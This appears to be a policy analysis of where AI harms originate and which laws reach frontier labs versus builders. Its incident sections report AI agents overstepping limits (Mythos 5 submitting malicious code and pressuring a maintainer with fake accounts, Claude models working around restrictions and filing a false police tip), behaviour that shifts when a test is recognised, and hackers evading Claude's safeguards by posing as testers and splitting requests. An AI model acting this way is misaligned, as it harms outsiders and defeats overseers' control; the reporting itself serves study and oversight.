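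Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the last day and ruled out giving Cursor any future models, including the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them before. OpenAI also sells a rival coding agent, so it had a commercial reason to end the contract.

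The case supports both sides. A small company without its own frontier model created a product worth $60 billion, which is strong evidence that outsiders can find valuable uses for AI. But the company then became part of SpaceX, a frontier developer. If Cursor's tools change how most software gets written, an outside builder will deserve part of the credit for the idea, though SpaceX can now change or withdraw the product.

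It is also only one case. Harvey has stayed independent and trained its own model, and nobody has published a count of the successful AI start-ups that labs have bought, copied or cut off.

### Builders on rented models

Most outside builders appear to rent closed models. If so, a lot of innovation happens outside the labs, but the labs can stop much of it. The market would resemble the iPhone App Store more than the early personal computer, and the wide adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would depend on a few suppliers.

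The data support this only moderately. OpenRouter's figures show that most tokens there go to closed models, but a few large customers could account for much of that total while thousands of small builders use open weights. Anthropic's revenue shows heavy use of rented models, but not how much of that revenue comes from companies that build products. The science papers concern researchers, most of whom are not selling anything. No public data set counts builders and records which models their products depend on.

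The claim is most likely to be true in the United States and Europe. It may be false in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services and the leading domestic developers publish their models' weights. Chinese builders can also download models from ModelScope, a site that Hugging Face's figures do not cover.

Some builders who rent models are more vulnerable than others. A builder who rents an open-weight model can move it to another host, while a customer of a closed model has to retest the product on a different model and perhaps rewrite its instructions. Because new open-weight models gain users quickly, Aubakirova and colleagues infer that switching is fairly easy. Cursor could also keep selling its editor with other models after OpenAI's decision.

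A builder can therefore often survive a single lab's refusal. The problem is more serious if several labs refuse at once, if a government orders them all to refuse, or if the product needs an ability that only one lab offers. In the first two cases, the builder could fall back on open-weight models, which in late 2026 are several months behind the leading labs' models. In the third, the builder has to wait for another developer to match that ability.

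## Where recorded AI harms have come from

Wide adoption gives more people the chance to do harm with AI as well as good. Journalists, researchers and AI companies have documented thousands of harmful cases, and these records are the most direct evidence on whether harm starts with frontier labs or with builders. But the records are incomplete, because people can see much more of what happens on a closed service than on a private computer.

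### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images that show a real person undressed or in a sexual situation. They allow a rare comparison because people have made them in large numbers with both modified open-weight models and a frontier company's own product.

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected data on all 34,439 modified models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image generators. Almost every one seemed designed to produce photorealistic pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since Civitai opened in November 2022.

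About 80% of the models were LoRA adaptations, made with the same method Harvey used on Kimi K3. Their makers started from an open-weight image generator, usually Stability AI's Stable Diffusion or Black Forest Labs' Flux, and trained it on photographs of the person. According to online guides, 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory were enough. New uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux.

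Of more than 2,000 deepfake models examined closely, 96% depicted women. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One account uploaded 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags out. Nobody knows how many images people made with these models, or how many of those were sexual.

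xAI, the frontier developer that makes the chatbot Grok, also owned the social network X in January 2026. Around the new year, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and it often did so in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million.

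This estimate has its own weaknesses. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It did not check the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell how many people had been fully dressed in the originals or had agreed to the change. The group was also in a long dispute with X, which had sued it over earlier research, though a judge dismissed that case in 2024.

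| | Celebrity models on Civitai | Grok's images on X |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Tools, and downloads of them | Pictures, estimated from a sample |
| Period | About 26 months | 11 days |
| Was the content sexual? | Usually unknown | Yes, on a broad definition |
| Did it show an identifiable person? | Almost always | Often, but nobody checked each case |

Comparing the two requires knowing how many sexual images each download led to. One image for every five downloads would equal Grok's total, but matching Grok's daily rate would take about 14 images per download. Either figure is possible, since some people never use the models they download and others may make thousands of images. Surveys of victims avoid this problem but seldom identify the tool used. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of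 someone connected with their school.

In the Grok case, a frontier company's own product caused this harm on a very large scale without any outside builder. People could already make such pictures with other tools, but X users needed no graphics card or training. They only had to type a request under someone's photograph, and that ease probably explains much of the volume. The Civitai models show that builders can cause the same harm without a frontier lab, since neither Stability AI nor Black Forest Labs trains leading general-purpose models.

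The two cases differ more in what happened once people objected. xAI limited image requests on X to paying users on 9 January and said a few days later that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media then reported that users had copied thousands of these models to Hugging Face.

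Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. The investigation concerned X as a site that carries users' posts. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok app made such images because of how the act treats chatbots.

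### Hacking and influence campaigns

Most public accounts of AI misuse by governments and criminals come from the labs whose models they used. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state built software around Claude Code and used it to attack about 30 organisations, breaking into a few. To get past Claude's safeguards, they told the model it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and they split the attack into small requests that looked harmless.

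Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the attacks, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions in each one. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Over about ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts it identified. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for others to check its claims.

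Anthropic passes the prevention test, since it could cut the hackers off, but it acted only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

OpenAI's reports of misuse suggest that AI plays a smaller role in influence campaigns. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) describes two operations whose accounts OpenAI had banned. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know its purpose. They also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so widely that officials denied them.

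The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments attracted little attention. In both cases, the operators seem to have gained most from old methods such as a front organisation and false identities. But OpenAI can see only what people asked ChatGPT to write, not what else they used.

Investigators have documented fewer attacks that involved open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands to run on an infected computer. The team suspected a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The software sent its requests to a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have refused them. Investigators identified the model because its name and the requests were in the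 malicious code.

In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network firewalls in over 55 countries. The hacker had left a server open to the internet, and an independent analysis of its contents found that the hacker's tools included Claude and DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access to the models, so the hacker may have used DeepSeek without running a private copy.

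### Harms to chatbot users

When someone talks to a lab's own chatbot, the same company trained the model, designed the product and offers it to the public. This was also true of Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, when a 14-year-old American boy died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with one of them. Character.AI had trained its own models, though it was not one of the leading labs.

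Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the boy's death as an example in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. They attribute the death mainly to a design that encouraged him to rely on the chatbot as if it were a person. The app also did not direct users to crisis help when they mentioned harming themselves. Each message could look acceptable on its own, so a filter that checked messages one at a time could have missed the danger.

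Character.AI ran its app on its own service, so it could change the app for everyone. In late 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

OpenAI has faced similar lawsuits, including one from the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. It denies responsibility for his death. That October, the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. People in distress may turn to a chatbot for help, so the figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. It does show how much the developer of a closed model can learn about its users. Nobody could make the same estimate for people who run open-weight models at home.

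Jiao and colleagues found that reported harms to children occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting, and less often alongside defects in the model itself. These findings do not show whether labs or downstream builders were responsible, because the categories do not identify which company made the decision. A lab can, for example, choose an unsuitable setting for its own chatbot. The coders agreed only moderately on the main failure in each case, and the researchers call the findings provisional.

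Some recorded harms trace back to deployers outside the AI industry. In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The system made an ordinary error, but the school did not require a person to confirm the alert before police responded.

### When models cause harm during tests

In 2026 AI agents also harmed outsiders without anyone telling them to. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta broke into American and Australian companies and public bodies hundreds of times. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of such behaviour.

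*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a hacking exercise in July in which AISI staff had left internet access on and safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. AISI reports that no harm resulted.

Staff then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may come partly from recognising a test and might not carry over to real work. In its assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

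On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed cases in which it had both developed the model and made the mistake. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during Anthropic's tests and everyday internal work. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

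One of the models was Claude Haiku 4.5, which submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported that police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and customers had been using it since October 2025. So an accident like this does not require an unreleased system, and it could happen at any company that gives an agent a web browser. The recorded cases cluster at the labs partly because the labs run many agents on difficult tasks, and partly because they keep logs and have started to search them. But a small firm may never learn that its agent filled in a form on somebody else's website.

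### What 9,001 incidents show

Allmendinger and colleagues published the largest collection of AI incidents in November 2026. They merged three public databases, removed duplicates and kept 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two-thirds come from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, whose monitor collects news reports automatically. Human editors chose the rest.

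The researchers used a language model to identify the provider and the deployer in each record. The provider develops a system and offers it under its own name, and the deployer runs it. Sometimes one company is both. In April 2026, for example, hackers took over Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account, by getting Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new e-mail addresses. Meta both built and ran the assistant.

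Allmendinger and colleagues do not report how often the two were the same company. They do report how often a company had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before an incident:

- In 58% of the incidents in which the company was only the provider.
- In 38% of those in which it was both provider and deployer.
- In 24% of those in which it was only the deployer.

The figure was 45% across all the incidents they could test. If the three groups together cover those incidents, companies that only deployed somebody else's system can account for at most about 39% of them, since a larger share would pull the average below 45%, and companies that were both provider and deployer could account for anything from none to about two-thirds.

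Providers therefore seem to have been involved in most of these incidents, but a provider need not be a frontier lab, because a company that builds a product on another company's model is the provider of that product. When Allmendinger and colleagues also counted the suppliers of components, such as the model inside another company's system, they could add only 53 incidents. That could mean that suppliers are seldom involved, but journalists also often don't know which model a product uses.

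The definitions also affect the count for chatbots. Because private users do not count as deployers, the researchers list only a provider, Google, for Gemini's message telling a student to die. A count of cases where one company was both provider and deployer would therefore leave out many harms in private conversations with a lab's own chatbot.

The 45% and the limits derived from it cover only 1,901 incidents, because the researchers needed companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That excludes OpenAI, which has more incidents in the whole collection than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's owner. TikTok, Anthropic and X have the next most among the excluded companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901, and many of Tesla's incidents involve its driver-assistance software. The sample is therefore a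 poor guide to harms from general-purpose models.

The sample also leaves out most deliberate misuse. Malicious use makes up 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the sample. The records for 1,706 of the 3,828 cases of malicious use name no AI company or other organisation, so they don't show whether a scammer used ChatGPT, an app built on somebody else's model, or a modified copy of a model running on a home computer.

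### What the records miss

Only the developers of closed models can look through their users' requests and publish what they find, so the records would show more criminal use of closed models even if criminals used closed and open-weight models equally.

The size of this effect depends on how often anyone detects the misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals commit 100 frauds with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones. If investigators identify the model in half of the closed cases and 5% of the open ones, closed models will account for 50 of the 55 known cases, or 91%, although their true share is 50%.

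Open-weight models leave some evidence, as the malicious code in Ukraine and the hacker's open server showed, but investigators have to find it case by case. The evidence on deepfakes is less one-sided, with gaps for both open-weight and company-run models. Hawkins and colleagues could count the modified models because people share them publicly, but the pictures made with them remain hidden. Campaigners could count the pictures Grok posted on X, but only xAI knows how many more pictures people made privately in the Grok app.

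Labs also choose what to disclose, so a lab that publishes long accounts of misuse may look worse than one that never checks. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. Journalists reported most of the rest, and they write more about large companies in English-speaking countries. Companies' accusations can also be recorded as incidents. The AI Incident Database includes Anthropic's distillation accusation against three Chinese developers, and Anthropic is the main source for that entry.

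Builders who publish modified models say very little about how others might misuse them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to models on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the standard template unfilled. About 2% of all the cards had useful information about risks.

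Misuse made up only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, but at the start of 2025 it accounted for over 22% of the harms recorded in the AI Incident Database. Fraud and targeted manipulation were the largest part of that misuse. Many builders copy the original model's risk section, so they may not have considered what their own changes allow.

Harms also take time to be recorded. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, a record typically appeared 117 days after the harm began. Their collection ends on 6 September 2026, less than six weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so it contains almost nothing about harms from the strongest open-weight models.

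Few recorded attacks have used open-weight models. Lack of ability is not a convincing explanation, because these models are only months behind closed ones in AISI's tests of hacking skill. Criminals may prefer closed models because they are better and need no special hardware, as long as the safeguards are easy to get around. The 2025 espionage campaign fits that explanation. But there would also be few recorded attacks if attackers had moved to open-weight models and nobody had noticed, so the small number is weak evidence that closed models cause more harm.

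### Mass-casualty attacks

No recorded attack shows AI giving terrorists the means to kill on a large scale. The closest cases are small, such as one in January 2025, when a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring several other people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said it had given him publicly available information along with warnings. Researchers have to rely on forecasts and tests to assess the risk of larger attacks.

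*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, imagines that such an attack has happened and works backwards to its likely causes. It defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, thresholds taken from some frontier AI laws. The paper examines mistakes by developers, model distributors and governments as possible causes, and ends with nine predictions that future events could prove wrong.

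Casper expects the first one to involve biological, chemical or cyber weapons, the three dangers that developers and government testers focus on. He thinks the attackers will probably use either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

His forecast excludes little except a well-protected closed model, so it does not settle whether the largest impacts would come from labs or builders. The choice of model would still affect who could prevent the attack. The developer of a closed model could refuse the attackers at any time before the attack, but once a developer has released open weights, prevention would depend on websites that distribute models, sellers of dangerous materials and the police.

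The money threshold may also be a poor test of terrorism. The Binance theft, two weeks after the paper appeared, far exceeded the threshold, but the thieves seem to have been motivated by money.

Closed models already offer attackers some help. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. All four models come from frontier developers that could have refused the requests. Attackers with a plan still need materials, people and time to act before the police find them, so the result is better evidence about the safeguards than about how many attacks to expect.

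Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer paper, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, in 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and she concludes that it now uses AI in combat and daily operations and has become deadlier as a result. Accounts from a few former members are not enough to establish how much of the group's violence depends on AI, but they are better evidence of real use than laboratory tests.

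*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. These tasks need only ordinary writing, translation and image-making, which open-weight models already do well. If terrorists mostly use AI for these tasks, the newest frontier models will matter less than the tools anyone can already download. A biological attack could be different, because the attackers might need help only the strongest models can give.

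## What laws aimed at frontier developers reach

Most laws written for advanced AI place their heaviest duties on the few companies that train the largest models. These rules can prevent a harm only if the harm depends on something those companies still control.

### Five conditions for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that an activity must pass through, controlled by few enough actors that a government can enforce rules there. It has to meet five conditions:

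- The activity cannot happen without this step.
- Few actors control the step.
- The government can identify those actors.
- They are within reach of its law.
- Going around the step is costly or slow.

Frontier developers meet these conditions for some activities and not for others.

| Condition | Training a frontier model | Using a closed model | Using downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it pass through the developer? | Yes | Yes | Not after release |
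| Do few actors control it? | Yes | Yes, the developer and its cloud partners | No |
| Can a government identify them? | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Are they within legal reach? | Only some, for any one government | Usually | Depends on where the user lives |
| Is going around costly or slow? | Yes | Yes at first, less so after some months | No |

The last condition weakens over time, because a customer whom a lab refuses can switch to an open-weight model once one catches up. A lab's nationality also matters because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, governments can regulate only within their borders. The US government can give orders to Anthropic but not to Moonshot, a Chinese lab.

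### How the laws choose their targets

The European Union's AI Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a heavier set for the most advanced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, give builders the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

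The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries "systemic risk". The provider must also test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Because companies plan their computing in advance, they may have to do this before training ends.

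These duties began in August 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models on sale before they began generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, and can order it to withdraw a model.

American states use a higher compute threshold, a revenue test, or both.

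| Law | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days and, for the larger companies, a published safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
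| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any state. The audits could matter because the California and New York laws depend heavily on what developers publish about themselves.

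### What the thresholds miss

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training starts, but the European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, which is below the EU threshold, yet the model nearly matched GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold but below California's, though that figure is speculative. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer in California if it had trained any other model above 10²⁶.

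Better training methods also allow models with the same abilities to fall below a fixed computing threshold. If these methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. The EU would then no longer presume that a model with the same abilities posed a systemic risk.

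The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. But a provider above the threshold can also argue that its model is not among the most advanced, a standard that the Commission treats as rising over time. A rising standard suits dangers that come from a model being ahead of all others. It suits attacks on poorly maintained computers less well, because a model that was good enough for them last year is still good enough after better ones appear.

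Revenue tests spare small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue can lag far behind capability. Anthropic took in $386 million in 2024, when it was already one of the leading labs. California's $500 million test uses the previous year's revenue, so it would have left Anthropic out of the large-developer category in 2025. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a lab with a rich parent company cannot avoid it by earning little itself.

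*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) points out that none of the compute thresholds covers computing done after training. In one of its illustrations, a developer gets a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations to perform like one trained with 10²⁶ by letting it reason longer or try more often. The researchers Ansari surveys disagree about how useful thresholds are, but most of those who favour them also want capability tests and monitoring.

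### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

A builder who fine-tunes a model does not usually take on the duties of a model provider. The Commission applies those duties if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working rule, that means a modification that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

For Kimi K2.5, a third of Epoch AI's estimate is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ calculations. If a modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of one of its thresholds, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not.

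Harvey's Tenet shows how high this line is. Harvey used about 150 chips over two months. Suppose that each chip ran the whole time and managed 6 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, a plausible figure for recent Nvidia chips:

150 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 6 × 10¹⁴ = 4.7 × 10²³ calculations

Harvey started from Kimi K3, which probably took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, so Harvey's threshold would be at least 3.3 × 10²⁴. Harvey used about a seventh of that. Even if its chips were three times as fast as assumed, it would have been well below the threshold.

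Under the fallback rule, a model developer that keeps its training compute secret can make its customers' legal position worse. If Harvey had used the same 4.7 × 10²³ calculations on K2.5, it would have been under the threshold based on Epoch AI's estimate of K2.5's training compute, but 14 times over the fallback threshold if it had no way to estimate that compute.

The European Commission says in its official FAQ that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. These new providers must document only their own changes, unless the original model carries systemic risk, in which case they must also meet the full safety duties. The Commission set the compute threshold as a proportion rather than a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from adapting small models.

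The one-third rule measures how much training a builder did, which is a poor guide to whether the result is dangerous. Someone who removes a model's safeguards, or restores knowledge that its developer filtered out, may need less than $100 of computing. The guidelines leave room to treat a small but dangerous change as significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative. They are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. But a builder has no reason to expect a small change to be treated as significant, and a regulator would first have to learn of it.

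### A lab that uses its model internally

The same laws impose very different duties on four actors who might all use the same capability.

| Actor | EU AI Act | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab using an unreleased model | Possibly a provider's duties, depending on the use | Safety framework and risk reports |
| Chinese open-weight developer | A provider's duties, including those for systemic risk above 10²⁵ | Duties only if it passes the compute or revenue tests |
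| Start-up fine-tuning that developer's model | Duties for its product, usually not for the model | None |
| Person running the model at home | None for private use | None |

Whether EU law reaches a lab's unreleased model depends largely on whether the model counts as being on the market. The Commission says it does if the company uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product it sells. A model that writes the code for the lab's public chatbot may therefore count, but one used only for research may not. Ansari cites legal research that finds few exceptions for internal use, but he thinks the practical duties are undeveloped.

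California's law addresses internal use more directly. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state's emergency office summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The law's definition of a reportable incident is narrower. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

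OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke out of their tests in 2026, so whether OpenAI had to report the breakouts under this definition would depend on how the company judged the risk. None of these laws requires a lab to get permission before training a model or using it internally.

### A Chinese developer and its customers

Moonshot becomes a provider in the EU when it makes K3's weights available for download there, wherever the company is based. If it uploads them to a site such as Hugging Face, Moonshot is still the provider, not the site. With 20,000 chips at the speed assumed for Harvey, Moonshot would pass 10²⁵ calculations in about ten days and 10²⁶ in a little over three months. K3 is therefore very likely above the EU's threshold and may be above California's.

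The EU exempts open-source developers from some paperwork if their models carry no systemic risk. K3 would probably not qualify even if there were no compute threshold, because Moonshot's licence requires large companies that resell access to make a separate agreement. The Commission lists such requirements among the terms that disqualify a licence.

It is less certain that the EU could make Moonshot comply. A fine is hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe, though Moonshot may want to keep selling its services there. Duties to test a model also have most of their effect before release, and developers' own usage rules add little afterwards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face mentioned an acceptable-use policy.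 About 61% had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room for such a policy.

A start-up that fine-tunes K3 would rarely cross the one-third line, so it would owe duties for its product, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not for the model. If the product ranks job applicants or does other work that the EU considers high-risk, heavier duties will apply from 2 December 2027. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the duties to that date this summer.

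If the original developer clearly rules out using or distributing its model in the EU, a start-up or any other company that sells a product containing the model there becomes the model's provider. A Chinese developer could use such a clause to pass its duties to a much smaller European customer that knows little about how the model was trained.

The same start-up has no obligations under California's SB 53, because the law counts only the computing power that the developer itself used. The law also does not require anyone to retest a model after the start-up changes it.

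### A person at home

The EU does not count private users as deployers, so someone running K3 or a smaller model for personal purposes has no duties under the act. Mayer Brown explains that the act's new ban on "nudifier" systems covers companies that sell systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, companies that sell systems without reasonable safeguards against this, and deployers who use them for it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban could apply to a company in xAI's position, but not to a private user with a modified image generator.

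Ordinary criminal law still covers what the person does with the model, including fraud, hacking and, in many countries, publishing such images. The police usually have to discover the crime first, and they may never learn which model the person used.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

The export order that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can act through a lab. Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June as versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected defenders of important software.

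Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received the order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a copy of the letter described in a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The letter cited laws on technology that a hostile country's military intelligence could use, but did not explain the danger.

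Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic complied anyway, and cut off Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic later reported that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

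On 26 June, a second letter eased the restriction by allowing a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on standards for releases. The government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

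By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to promptly report serious ways around their safeguards. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The order also affected Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch to vetted partners at the government's request, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

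### Was access to Fable an export?

The order rested on a contested reading of the law. Export controls normally apply when a product or technical information leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. Fable's weights stayed on servers run by Anthropic and its partners, and users saw only its answers. Tech Policy Press describes this as access to a capability crossing borders, rather than possession of the technology.

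Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for treating remote access as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

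The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign company extract a model's abilities from its answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet under the rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

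### What the order could and could not stop

Anthropic met four of the five conditions clearly enough for the order to work within hours. All use of the two models passed through Anthropic or its cloud partners, the government knew whom to write to, and an American company was unlikely to defy the order, whatever the courts might eventually decide.

Whether the fifth condition was met depended on the ability at issue. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who wanted to repeat what the Amazon researchers had done could use another model. No other model matched the more advanced hacking skills of Mythos 5, so the order did withhold those, but mostly from defenders. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* (2026). Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, which it cited as evidence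 that customers could not rely on American models.

The episode also shows that control over a lab can be effective even when it is not well directed. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the government could not have recalled the copies with the same letter, even if it had been right about the danger.

### The most dangerous step, or the wrong one

Supporters of frontier rules can point out that rules for downstream builders would not cover an accident inside a lab before release. The period before release is also a developer's last chance to find a danger in an open-weight model and hold it back. A few large companies can afford testing far more easily than the many small firms that adapt their models.

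Anthropic supports binding rules of this kind. After the Fable order, it asked for a transparent legal process that applied equally to all frontier developers. Such rules could burden Anthropic's smaller competitors, but they would also limit Anthropic's freedom to release models.

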